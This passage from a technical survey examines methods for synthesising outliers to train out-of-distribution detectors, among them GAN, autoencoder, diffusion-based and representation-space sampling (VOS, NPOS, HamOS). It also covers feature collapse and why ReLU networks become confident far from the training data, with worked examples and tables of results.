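where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$, $t_j$ is its target and $w_j$ is its weight vector. Both the probabilities and the targets add up to one, so the coefficients add up to zero, and the gradient is a combination of differences between the classes' weight vectors. These differences span only the directions that affect the class probabilities, of which there are at most nine for ten classes. If the representation has 512 numbers, the loss exerts no pull along the other 503. Changing the pixels will move the representation along some of them anyway, because the earlier layers bend the path, but nothing in the objective makes that movement cover them.

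Within the nine directions, the step moves away from the correct class and towards its rivals, so it misses the side of each class that faces away from all the others, where the top probability typically keeps rising with distance. A builder could reverse the step to raise the probability of the correct class, and train the network to be uncertain about the result. This should put some outliers on that side, but none of the experiments above tests it.

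The Prior Network had trained on adversarial examples, yet a patient attacker could still find altered images that the network misclassified with low uncertainty. Malinin and Gales describe such an attacker as looking for "holes" in the model's understanding of the data, and the attack results suggest that training on one-step examples left some of them open. But a joint success rate doesn't show where the holes are in representation space or how the model responds to unfamiliar objects.

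### A generator at the edge of the data

Lee and colleagues tried to learn boundary outliers with a generative adversarial network (GAN). An ordinary GAN consists of two networks. The generator turns a random vector into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability $D(x)$ that an image is real. As they train against each other, the generator's images come to resemble the real data. For an outlier set, they should resemble the real data without quite belonging to it, so Lee and colleagues added the classifier, with parameters $\theta$, to the contest:

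$$\min_G \max_D \min_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{in}\big[-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{G}\big[KL(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, P_\theta(y \mid x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{in}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{G}\big[\log(1 - D(x))\big]$$

The subscripts *in* and $G$ mark averages over ID images and over generated images.

- The first term is the ordinary classification loss, and only the classifier affects it.
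- The second term measures how far the classifier's probabilities on generated images are from uniform. It equals the confidence loss minus a constant. The classifier can lower it by flattening its predictions, and the generator can lower it by producing images on which the predictions are already flat.
- The third term is high when the discriminator recognises real images as real.
- The fourth term is high when the discriminator recognises generated images as fake. The generator lowers it by making images that pass for real.

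The second and fourth terms conflict for the generator. Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and there are ten classes. A perfect imitation of a cat image from the training set might have $D = 0.5$, with the classifier 91% sure that it is a cat. The two terms then sum to $1.85 - 0.69 = 1.16$. An image of static that the discriminator rejects ($D = 0.01$) and that leaves the classifier completely uncertain scores about $-0.01$. A strange, nearly convincing animal with $D = 0.4$ and almost flat class probabilities scores $0.10 - 0.51 = -0.41$. The generator minimises the sum, so it should learn to produce images like the strange animal.

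Training repeats three steps:

1. Update the discriminator on a batch of real and generated images.
2. Update the generator, using the second and fourth terms.
3. Update the classifier, using the first two terms.

Lee and colleagues state that the procedure must converge because it always lowers the objective. That doesn't follow, since the discriminator's step raises it.

The method assumes that a classifier's confidence is a proxy for the density of the ID data. This is true only if the classifier is already uncertain outside the data, which is what training on the outliers is supposed to achieve. A classifier can also be uncertain because an image falls between two classes, so images between cats and dogs could satisfy the generator's objective without covering the outer boundary of either class.

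Lee and colleagues report that training this way raised the share of LSUN scenes detected, at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID data, from 14.0% to 39.1% for CIFAR-10 networks and from 46.3% to 98.9% for SVHN networks. With SVHN's house numbers as the outlier set, the CIFAR-10 network detected only 10.5%. Images from an ordinary GAN often helped too. Lee and colleagues suggest that such a GAN imitates the data imperfectly and so produces a few low-density images.

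#### The part of the boundary it misses

Lee and colleagues gave a two-dimensional demonstration in which the generated points lay around the edge of two clusters, as intended. But they had first trained the classifier on outliers drawn from a box around the data. Vernekar and colleagues object that this classifier had already learned to separate the clusters from the space outside them, so the generator only had to follow the classifier. If those outliers are available, the training set can be built without the generator.

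They repeated the experiment without the head start, training all three networks together on two-dimensional data. The generated points were close to the data but lacked variety and left part of the boundary uncovered, even after much tuning. In their later paper on generating outliers, Vernekar and colleagues got the same result with two classes of points on opposite parts of a sphere. They attribute this to the objective, which pushes the generator toward uncertain regions but doesn't require it to cover all of them. The second term is an average over the generated images, so covering one good stretch of the boundary lowers it as effectively as covering the whole boundary.

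Hendrycks and colleagues compared GAN outliers with real ones on images. They used Lee and colleagues' code with its default settings and tested a single network on every set of outliers, whereas Lee and colleagues had tuned a network for each set. Hendrycks and colleagues then trained the GAN-trained network further with OE, using 80 Million Tiny Images. FPR95 in the table treats OOD as the positive class.

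| ID data | Measure | No outliers | GAN | GAN, then OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the GAN slightly improved AUROC but made FPR95 worse. With OOD as the positive class, FPR95 depends on the outliers that are hardest to detect, because the detector has to catch 95% of them. The GAN may have helped on most sides of the data and left a few uncovered, though other explanations are possible. A GAN with carefully chosen settings might have done better. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't make this comparison on larger photographs or text because this type of GAN can't generate them reliably.

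### Outliers from an autoencoder

Vernekar and colleagues used the more direct construction described earlier instead of training networks against each other. This construction places some outliers just off the data manifold and others on it, at the edge of the data. They modeled MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, with a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses each image to eight numbers and a decoder turns those numbers back into an image. The autoencoder also receives the class label, so it models each digit separately. The method assumes that the decoder's possible outputs form the data manifold.

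The autoencoder makes it possible to find directions that leave the manifold. The Jacobian of the decoder is a matrix with one column for each of the eight numbers, and the column lists how every pixel changes when that number increases. A direction $v$ is perpendicular to the manifold if it is perpendicular to all the columns:

$$J^{\top} v = 0$$

For example, suppose a decoder turns one number $z$ into the three-pixel image $(z, z, 0)$. Its Jacobian is the single column $(1, 1, 0)$. One perpendicular direction is $(0, 0, 1)$, which brightens a pixel that is always dark in the data. Another is $(1, -1, 0)$, which gives different values to two pixels that are always equal in the data.

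For the outliers on the manifold, the method fits a Gaussian distribution to the compressed digits of each class, with mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$. It then samples points $z$ from the surface

$$(z - \hat\mu)^{\top}\, \hat\Sigma^{-1} (z - \hat\mu) = r^2$$

and decodes them into images. The radius $r$ is just large enough for the surface to enclose 95% of the training data. If the compressed digits really followed a Gaussian distribution in eight dimensions, $r$ would be about 3.9. By construction, 5% of the real training digits lie even farther out than these outliers, so some of the outliers may be perfectly good digits.

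The classifier trains on both kinds together, with a reject class weighted at 0.1. The table gives FPR95 with ID as the positive class. EMNIST contains handwritten letters, NotMNIST letters in printed fonts, and Fashion-MNIST small pictures of clothing.

| ID data | Test outliers | Autoencoder outliers | GAN outliers | ODIN | Top class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | EMNIST letters | 1.6% | 31.0% | 25.7% | 28.0% |
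| MNIST | NotMNIST | 0.0% | 26.5% | 11.3% | 13.1% |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 4.1% | 87.4% | 70.2% | 84.5% |
| MNIST digits 0–4 | MNIST digits 5–9 | 23.0% | 21.9% | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST classes 0–4 | Fashion-MNIST classes 5–9 | 19.7% | 55.8% | 29.2% | 73.5% |

The improvement on handwritten letters is large, and accuracy on the digits fell only from 99.0% to 98.9%. On the letters, training with GAN outliers did slightly worse than training with no outliers. Vernekar and colleagues take the difference between the two methods as evidence that their outliers cover the boundary better. The evidence is partial because the GAN-trained classifier used the confidence loss and theirs used a reject class, so the training objective may account for some of the gap. They also chose their settings partly by performance on NotMNIST, which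 contains printed letters, and this gives their detector some advantage on handwritten ones.

The method didn't help when half of the digits were held out as new classes, and the plain top class probability did best there, but it helped a great deal when half of the clothing classes were held out. The paper doesn't explain the difference. A decoder that has learned only the digits 0 to 4 may be unable to generate anything much like a 7, which would leave that side of the data without outliers, but it is unclear why the same limitation did less harm with clothing.

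The contribution of the perpendicular outliers is also uncertain. If 776 of the 784 directions are perpendicular to the manifold, ordinary random noise already has about 99% of its squared length in those directions, so the perpendicular outliers are nearly the same as faint noise. Even the largest step, of length 1, changes a pixel by only about 0.04 on average. In the experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues, the network learned nothing useful about photographs from this kind of noise. It may work better on digits, which have uniform black backgrounds, or the decoded outliers may account for most of the gain.

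### Near-boundary images from large pretrained models

Unlike an autoencoder trained on digits, which can draw only digits and near-digits, image generators trained on a large part of the web can draw almost anything. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses several such models in a method called SynOOD, with the thousand classes of ImageNet as the ID data.

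For a photograph of a panda, SynOOD works as follows:

1. LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, lists what else is in the picture, such as bamboo, a tourist, leaves and a railing.
2. Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator, partly covers the photograph with noise and reconstructs it with that list as its prompt. The new picture keeps the style and setting, but the bamboo may take the panda's place.
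3. A ResNet50 classifier computes an energy score for the new picture, which measures how much it looks like ID data.
4. The gradient of that score shows how to adjust the initial noise, and the generator draws the picture again. Three rounds are enough.

The paper assumes that making the background of a photograph its subject produces an image that is close to the ID data but no longer in it. In its examples, lipsticks become flowers in the same setting, and a cheeseburger becomes its separate ingredients. Neither image is clearly outside ImageNet, because daisies are one of its classes and some people would still call the second image a cheeseburger.

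The gradient step works like an adversarial attack, but it changes the generator's starting noise instead of the pixels, so the result tends to remain a plausible picture. Anyone reimplementing the method should check the direction of the step. In the paper's description the panda gradually disappears, but the loss as printed would make the picture look more like ID data to the classifier.

Li and colleagues used about 50,000 of these images to adapt CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their detector compares an input with the names of the ImageNet classes and with about 11,000 "negative labels", which are names of other things, and flags the input if it matches the negative labels too well. They trained CLIP to match each synthetic image with a suitable negative label, first by adjusting a small layer after the image encoder and then by adjusting the representations of about half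 of the negative labels.

SynOOD had an average FPR95 of 14.27% over four sets of test outliers, compared with 25.40% for NegLabel, the method it builds on. This 11.13-point difference is the paper's headline improvement. The best competing method in the comparison, CSP, had an FPR95 of 17.51%, about three points higher than SynOOD's.

To test whether closeness to the ID data matters, Li and colleagues replaced the edited ImageNet photographs with images of the negative labels that a text-to-image diffusion model generated from scratch. With the same training afterwards, FPR95 was 21.93% using the generated images, compared with 14.27% using the photographs edited step by step. This supports using outliers near the ID data, although the two sets of images may differ in more than their closeness to it.

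The gains were uneven, however. FPR95 fell from 35.59% to 12.12% on the Places dataset of scenes and from 43.56% to 22.94% on textures, but it barely changed on SUN, which also contains scenes (from 20.53% to 20.46%). On a separate benchmark that groups outliers by difficulty, it fell from 25.73% to 17.11% for far outliers but only from 74.74% to 71.68% for near ones. The generated images helped more with far outliers than with near ones, although they were designed to lie near the boundary. One edited picture per photograph probably can't cover every way a new object might resemble one of a thousand classes.

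Much of SynOOD's gain comes from models and data outside the task. LLaVA names things that appear in ImageNet photographs but are not their subject. Stable Diffusion supplies the appearance of those things, and so provides information about the manifold beyond the ID data. CLIP connects names to images, and the negative labels are an existing list of possible outliers. Only the ResNet50 classifier and the photographs being edited belong to the task.

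The earlier argument that synthetic outliers add no information about where OOD data will turn up doesn't apply here, because these outliers are made with pretrained models and not from the training examples alone. But they add this information only in domains that the pretrained models cover. The test sets consist of ordinary photographs of animals, plants, places and surfaces, which web-trained models cover well. For sounds from a factory machine or scans from a new type of medical instrument, there may be no model that can list what else the data might contain or generate a convincing near miss.

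## Generating outliers in representation space

A classifier of factory sounds may have no suitable generative model, but it computes a representation of every input, as all neural networks do. Representations consist of ordinary numbers even when the inputs are words, so a builder can change them by small amounts. They are also usually shorter than the inputs. For example, a network might turn the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR photograph into 512. Sampling outliers directly among the representations therefore seems applicable to any kind of data.

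The last layer can process a sampled vector $v$ like the representation of a real input, and the outlier loss then applies to the resulting logits. As with other outliers made only from training data, the usefulness of these vectors depends on the builder's assumptions, which differ from method to method.

### One Gaussian per class

Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), by Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, assumes that the representations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. Each class $k$ has its own mean $\hat\mu_k$, and all classes share a covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$. VOS samples vectors of $m$ numbers from each class's Gaussian and keeps those with a density below a small threshold $\epsilon$:

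$$\frac{1}{(2\pi)^{m/2}|\hat\Sigma|^{1/2}}\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12 (v-\hat\mu_k)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}(v-\hat\mu_k)\Big) < \epsilon$$

In practice, it draws 10,000 vectors per class and keeps the least likely one. A small extra network then learns to separate the energy of these outliers from that of ID data. The energy is $-\log\sum_j e^{o_j}$, where $o_j$ are the logits, so it is low when the logits are high.

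VOS outliers are very close to the ID data by construction. If the Gaussian assumption were exactly right, each outlier would be the least likely of 10,000 ID representations. If representations have 512 dimensions, that outlier would be only about 12% farther from the class mean than a typical ID representation, after adjusting for the spread in each direction.

Du and colleagues tested VOS mainly on object detection, where a network draws a box around each object in a picture and classifies it. They trained on PASCAL VOC, which has 20 kinds of object, and took test outliers from another dataset, MS-COCO. FPR95, which here and below treats ID as the positive class, was 47.5% for VOS and 56.9% for the energy score without outliers. On CIFAR-10, VOS lowered it from 33.0% to 24.9%.

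The VOS paper also tested other outliers in the object detector. AUROC was 83.7% for the energy score without outliers, 88.7% for VOS and 90.2% for OE with real photographs. Gaussian noise unrelated to the ID representations reached 86.0%, so careful placement may account for only about half of VOS's gain. Adding noise to ID representations gave just 68.0%, perhaps because many of the noisy vectors stayed among the ID data.

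### Distances to neighbours instead of a Gaussian

Non-parametric outlier synthesis (NPOS), by Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, replaces the Gaussian with distances between neighbouring representations. It scales the ID representations to length 1 and computes the distance from each one to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the ID set $\mathbb{Z}$:

$$d_k(z, \mathbb{Z}) = \|z - z_{(k)}\|$$

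A large distance suggests that the representation is near the edge of the data. NPOS selects the ID examples with the largest distances and samples several candidates around each one:

$$v \sim \mathcal{N}\big(h(x_i),\, \sigma^2 I\big)$$

It keeps the candidate with the largest $d_k$ and discards the rest, which are more likely to lie among the ID data. This assumes that isolated ID examples lie on the boundary of the ID data and that a random step away from one leads outside it.

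A hypothetical class whose representations are single numbers shows how the two methods differ. Its six examples are at −3.2, −3, −2.8, 2.8, 3 and 3.2 (ignoring the scaling to length 1), with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 3.

- VOS fits a Gaussian whose density is highest at 0, in the middle of the empty gap. The least likely of 10,000 samples is typically about 12 units from 0, so the gap gets no outliers and the outer boundary is loose.
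- NPOS with $k=2$ finds distances of 0.2 for the examples at ±3 and 0.4 for the other four, so it samples around those four. Suppose that the candidates around 2.8 are 2.3, 2.9 and 3.3. Their distances are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3, so NPOS keeps 2.3, which is just inside the gap.

The noise level $\sigma$ matters more in high dimensions because candidates land further from the examples they started from. In 512 dimensions, the distance is typically about $22.6\sigma$. Keeping the most distant candidate moves the outliers even further away. *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection* (2023), which samples from a learned density model, found that drawing more candidates helped only up to a point. Beyond that, the selected outlier may be too far away to help the detector learn where the boundary is.

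Tao and colleagues fine-tuned the last layers of CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet-100, 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. NPOS had an FPR95 of 5.8%, compared with 19.2% for VOS and 41.9% for the top class probability of an ordinarily fine-tuned network. But NPOS also uses a loss that pulls the representations of each class together. With ordinary cross-entropy instead, its FPR95 was 17.9%, the same as for a nearest-neighbour score that uses no outliers. VOS improved to 15.1% when trained with the NPOS loss. The remaining gap between VOS and NPOS is the clearest evidence for choosing outliers by neighbour distance.

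### Turning sampled points back into images

*Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduces Dream-OOD, which converts sampled points into images that people can inspect. The method uses Stable Diffusion, which converts the words of a prompt into vectors before generating an image.

1. An image encoder learns to give each training photograph a representation $z$ close to the vector $T(y)$ for the name of its class. With temperature $t$, the loss is
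$$-\log\frac{\exp(T(y)^{\top}z/t)}{\sum_{j}\exp(T(y_j)^{\top}z/t)}$$
2. The method samples outliers among these representations in the same way as NPOS.
3. It puts a sampled vector in the prompt where the vector for the class name would normally go, and Stable Diffusion draws the result.
4. A classifier trains on the drawings as outliers.

Dream-OOD assumes that a vector far from the ID representations produces a picture with a different meaning. On ImageNet-100, it had an average FPR95 of 38.8%, compared with 44.0% for NPOS and 41.2% for ReAct, which uses no outliers. It did much worse than NPOS on textures, where its FPR95 was 54.0% and that of NPOS was only 9.0%.

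*BOOD* uses the same kind of encoder but replaces the random sampling with repeated FGSM steps, applied to the representation instead of the pixels. It selects the ID representations that need the fewest steps to cross into another class, moves them just past the boundary and decodes them into images. This assumes that useful outliers lie near the boundaries between classes. If the extra steps go too far, the decoded image may show the other class.

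BOOD lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 40.3% for Dream-OOD to 10.7%, but on ImageNet-100 it lowered FPR95 only from 38.8% to 35.4%. The CIFAR-100 results also varied between test sets, with an FPR95 of 0.2% on iSUN and 40.6% on Places365. iSUN and Places365 both consist largely of scene photographs, so the network may have learned to detect traces of image processing as well as unfamiliar content.

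Decoding loses much of the generality of working in representation space, because it requires a generator for the data and an encoder whose representations the generator can take as input. As with SynOOD, some of the gain may also come from the generator's own training data, since Stable Diffusion was trained on 5 billion captioned images.

### Other ways to choose the points

*Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a separate discriminator on its representations. Easy outliers are random points from the smallest box that contains a batch of ID representations. This assumes that ID data fill only narrow regions of the box, so nearly every random point is an outlier. For harder outliers, a generator imitates ID representations, and a gradient step moves each imitation towards a lower discriminator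 score.

On CIFAR-10 with TinyImageNet as test outliers, the method had an FPR95 of 5.0%, compared with 41.1% for the top class probability and 9.3% for the best competing method. Pei and colleagues object to the Gaussian assumption because ID data formed clearly non-Gaussian shapes in networks with two- or three-dimensional representations. But the choice between uniform and Gaussian sampling mattered little in larger representations. With two dimensions, uniform sampling had an AUROC of 96.5% and Gaussian sampling 94.3%, while with 512 dimensions both had 98.1%.

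HamOS, by Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, assumes that the important outliers lie between classes. It places representations on a sphere and starts halfway between two neighbouring classes, $a$ and $b$. From there it moves $z$ through a series of positions that favour a large average distance to both:

$$P(z) = \tfrac12\big(\|z - z_{a(k)}\| + \|z - z_{b(k)}\|\big)$$

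Here $z_{a(k)}$ and $z_{b(k)}$ are the $k$-th nearest neighbours of $z$ in classes $a$ and $b$. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats $z$ as a ball rolling over a surface of height $-\log P(z)$, with a random push at the start of each move. Each move can cover a long distance, so the outliers are more varied than those from small random steps. The method rejects moves into regions where ID data are much more likely than at the starting point.

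On CIFAR-10, HamOS had an FPR95 of 10.5%, compared with 14.4% for NPOS, which the paper reports as a relative improvement of 27.17%. CIDER, whose contrastive loss HamOS uses, reached 16.3% without outliers. Scoring by the top class probability gave 32.2%, so most of HamOS's improvement over that baseline doesn't require synthetic outliers.

*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* assumes that unfamiliar inputs depart from ID data in directions where the ID data vary little. It finds the main directions of variation, which together account for at least 90% of the variance, and sets them aside. It then moves from the centre $\mu$ along one of the remaining directions, or along their average:

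$$z_{ood} = \mu + \alpha v$$

The distance $\alpha$ is chosen at random from the range that puts the outlier's Mahalanobis score between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the scores of held-out ID data. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on outliers from the same domain as the ID classes, such as unfamiliar breeds of animal.

The limits are meant to exclude outliers that are trivially easy to detect, but they may not. If the score sums over 512 directions and the data are roughly Gaussian, a point that deviates in only one direction must deviate by about 24 standard deviations to reach the 95th percentile. Real ID data would almost never deviate that far, so a detector could recognise the outlier from that direction alone.

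### How the methods compare

The next table gives average FPR95. "Best without outliers" is the lowest figure in the same comparison for any method that trains without them.

| ID data | Experiments | Best without outliers | VOS | NPOS | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, CLIP | Tao and colleagues | 17.9% | 19.2% | 5.8% | – |
| ImageNet-1K, CLIP | Tao and colleagues | 42.2% | 43.2% | 37.9% | – |
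| ImageNet-100 | Du and colleagues | 41.2% | 49.0% | 44.0% | Dream-OOD, 38.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | *BOOD* | 65.7% | 74.0% | 46.7% | BOOD, 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Li and Zhang | 16.3% | 42.4% | 14.4% | HamOS, 10.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Li and Zhang | 49.6% | 58.6% | 51.4% | HamOS, 46.7% |
| ImageNet-1K | Li and Zhang | 45.6% | 46.0% | 50.4% | HamOS, 44.6% |

VOS did worse than the best method without outliers in all seven comparisons, and NPOS did worse in three. NPOS beat VOS in every comparison except the last. The newer methods did better in all of their comparisons, but their designers ran those experiments. As with real outliers, choosing the best method without outliers after seeing the results favors those methods.

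The score used at test time can matter more than the choice of outliers. On ImageNet-1K, switching HamOS from a nearest-neighbour distance to a score called Scale, with no other change, lowered FPR95 from 44.6% to 25.6%.

### Feature collapse

All these methods assume that real outliers have representations outside the ID region. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) show how this assumption can fail. They trained a network on two classes of points in a plane. The network mapped the plane onto a line, and the representation of a point from an empty part of the plane fell among those of the training data.

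A machine that sorts apples from lemons provides a simpler example. It measures colour, $x_1$, which is 1 for a red apple and −1 for a yellow lemon, and hardness, $x_2$, which is close to 0 for all the fruit. A red billiard ball has measurements (1, 5). Suppose the network computes the representation

$$h(x) = a x_1 + b x_2$$

Hardness doesn't help separate apples from lemons, so using it barely reduces the classification loss, and the usual penalty on large weights shrinks $b$ towards zero. With $a=1$ and $b=0$, the apple and the billiard ball both have the representation 1.

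The builder can now surround both kinds of fruit with outliers at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The detector learns a tight boundary around each kind but still accepts the billiard ball. Adding an outlier at 1 would make it reject the billiard ball, but also apples. No set of sampled representations can make the detector reject one and accept the other, because their representations don't contain the information that distinguishes them.

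A real outlier with measurements (1, 2) could help, because its loss depends on $b$. Gradient descent could lower that loss by making the network sensitive to hardness. If $b$ rose to 0.5, the apple would stay at 1 and the billiard ball would move to 3.5.

*Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes the same failure in networks that process graphs rather than images, where a density estimate on the representations gives collapsed outliers high confidence.

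However, collapse is not always severe. The Boundary Aware Learning detector used only the representations of a fixed classifier that had never trained on outliers, yet it caught 95% of the TinyImageNet outliers while accepting 95% of CIFAR-10. Those outliers can't have collapsed onto the ID data.

### Impossible and outdated representations

Sampling may also produce vectors that the network never could. In many image classifiers, the last steps before the class scores leave no negative numbers in the representation. Suppose the representation has 512 numbers, each with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A Gaussian with these values makes each number negative about 16% of the time, so practically every sampled vector contains some negatives. A detector could learn to flag negative numbers, which would be useless for real inputs.

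Dream-OOD and BOOD generate an image from each sampled vector. But the encoder may map that image to a different vector, so an image generated from a vector near the boundary may not have a representation near the boundary.

Sampled outliers also have to change as the representations change during training. VOS keeps the latest 1,000 representations of each class and updates its Gaussians at every step. On ImageNet-100, NPOS trains on ID data alone for the first half of training, then adds outliers once the representations have formed. Dream-OOD and BOOD generate their images before the detector trains, so the images stay fixed while the detector's representations change.

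### Can better encoders prevent collapse?

*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) divides the remedies into two groups. Some make distances between representations reflect distances between inputs, while others force the network to preserve more information about the input.

van Amersfoort and colleagues take the distance-based approach. They aim for an encoder that satisfies

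$$L_1\|x-x'\| \le \|h(x)-h(x')\| \le L_2\|x-x'\|$$

for positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$. The lower limit stops different inputs from collapsing together, and the upper limit stops small changes from having large effects. They approximate this with residual connections, which carry a layer's input forward unchanged, and a cap on how much each layer can stretch its input.

With the constraint, the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN rose from 49.8% to 95.9% for one model and from 87.6% to 95.8% for another. But the unconstrained encoders also had a different architecture, which may explain part of the improvement. The lower limit can't hold for all inputs, because no continuous function can compress 3,072 numbers into 640 without giving some different inputs the same output. Even where it holds, it preserves pixel distances, which are a poor guide to what an image shows.

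Training the encoder jointly with the sampled outliers is only a limited remedy. No input produced the sampled vectors, so the earlier layers receive a training signal only through the ID examples. In the fruit machine, this could rearrange the representations of apples and lemons but would hardly teach the network to measure hardness, because hardness barely varies among these fruits.

In practice, though, real outliers do move away from the ID data. Li and Zhang measured the average angle between test outliers and ID classes in representation space as 59° for CIDER, 71° for NPOS and 79° for HamOS. Because these are averages, a minority of outliers may still have collapsed.

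Contrastive training pulls the representations of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. It improves detection, as the results for CIDER and NPOS show, but compact classes don't guarantee that outliers will be far from them. In Li and Zhang's measurements, SSD+ had the most compact classes (16°) but also the smallest angle between ID data and outliers (21°). Pulling a class together can even encourage collapse if it removes details that would have distinguished an outlier.

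A pretrained encoder has learned distinctions that the current task doesn't need. If the fruit machine used an encoder trained on all kinds of objects, hardness might remain as a second number in the representation. Hardness would vary little among fruit, so it is the kind of direction that *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* explores.

The results with CLIP support this reply. NPOS had an FPR95 of 5.8% on ImageNet-100 with CLIP and 4.7% with a larger version of CLIP, but 44.0% in the Dream-OOD experiments, which didn't use CLIP as the classifier. The set-ups differ in other ways, and CLIP's own training images may again have resembled the test outliers. CLIP had an FPR95 of 24.7% before any training on ImageNet-100, so much of the improvement comes from the encoder. Someone building an outlier set for factory sounds would first need an encoder trained on a comparably wide range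 of sounds.

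## Choosing a training objective that closes the boundary

The detector's boundary can stay open even with a good encoder and outliers on every side of the ID data. The outlier loss controls the network's output at the outliers, but beyond them the output depends on how the network extrapolates. Some losses make the network much more likely to keep rejecting inputs as they get farther from the ID data.

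### Why confidence returns far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the result about ReLU networks mentioned at the start. These networks alternate weighted sums with a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. This divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every class score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The argument has four steps:

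1. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves outwards along a ray. The regions are convex and finite in number, so the ray eventually enters one region and stays there.
2. In that region, the score of class $k$ is linear in $\alpha$:
$$o_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$
3. The class with the largest slope $v_k \cdot x$ pulls ahead of every other class, and its lead grows in proportion to $\alpha$.
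4. Softmax depends only on these leads, so the probability of that class tends to 1.

The result holds for almost every $x$, provided that no region gives two classes identical weights $v_k$, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. The result also covers leaky ReLU, convolutions, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling. Dividing the logits by a temperature doesn't help, because it only slows the growth of the lead.

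The theorem holds regardless of the loss. To keep the class probabilities uniform at any distance from the data, the confidence loss would have to give all the class logits exactly the same slope in each outer region, and a finite outlier set can't enforce that.

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and a single input number. Class A's data lie between 1 and 3, and the outliers on that side lie between 4 and 5. After training with the confidence loss, A's lead over B for inputs above 4 is

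$$s(x) = 0.05\,(x - 4.5)$$

| Input | A's lead | Top class probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.025 | 50.6% |
| 5 | 0.025 | 50.6% |
| 50 | 2.275 | 90.7% |
| 100 | 4.775 | 99.2% |

The loss on the outliers is within 0.0001 of its minimum, so training has almost nothing left to correct. But the small remaining slope makes the network confident at 50.

If the outliers had covered the range from 4 to 20 with the same maximum lead of 0.025, the slope would have been only about 0.003, and the top probability at 50 would have been 53%. This may be why Lee and colleagues' network still had low confidence out to 50. They trained it on outliers that filled the box $[-20,20]^2$ rather than only lining the edge of the data.

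Adding a reject class changes what happens beyond the outliers. Its loss keeps falling as the reject score's lead grows, so training favours a lead that is large and rising. If the lead over class A is $3(x-3.5)$, the reject class gets 82% probability at $x = 4$ and 99% at $x = 5$, and its lead at $x = 50$ is 139.5. The theorem still applies, but the network now assigns inputs far from the data to the reject class.

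The theorem assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily large, but pixel values have limits. If they run from 0 to 1, no two CIFAR images can be more than about 55 units apart. These limits weaken the result for images, but the problem remains. Vernekar and colleagues point out that high confidence only requires one score to be far enough above the others, which can happen within the limits.

Changing the model is another option. In a radial basis function network, each score is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples. The bumps fade with distance, so all scores approach zero far from the training data and the class probabilities become uniform. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) presents a method that guarantees low confidence far from the training data and works with ReLU networks. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution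 Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines a classifier with a binary discriminator between in-distribution data and outliers, and proves that the joint model becomes less confident as inputs move away from the training data.

### The two-dimensional experiment

Vernekar and colleagues compared two networks, one trained with the confidence loss and the other with a reject class. They trained both on their two Gaussian classes, centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), and on outliers close to those classes. They then tested the networks on points spread evenly over the box $[-50,50]^2$, excluding the ID regions.

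The network trained with the confidence loss was highly confident about many points far from both classes. The network with the reject class assigned the test outliers to that class. The results were similar with different numbers of hidden units and input dimensions. They were also similar with sigmoid activations, although fewer distant points got high confidence. Sigmoid outputs are bounded, so they can't grow along a ray the way ReLU outputs do.

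When the training outliers also came from the whole box, both objectives worked. The test outliers then came from the same distribution as the training outliers, so the networks hardly had to extrapolate.

Vernekar and colleagues recommend a reject class for boundary outliers but say they can't guarantee that it will score highest in every direction. The loss doesn't require the reject class to keep the highest score beyond the farthest outlier, and on a side without outliers an ordinary class can still score highest at any distance.

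### Conflicting evidence from images

Lee and colleagues had already tried a reject class on images and found it worse. Their outlier set was SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. They also name SVHN as the in-distribution data in the appendix text, but the classification accuracies match those from their CIFAR-10 experiments. The results in their table are AUROC scores.

| Test outliers | No outliers in training | Confidence loss | Reject class |
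|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (same source as the outlier set) | 46.6% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 39.6% | 31.8% | 5.2% |
| LSUN | 40.7% | 34.8% | 5.6% |
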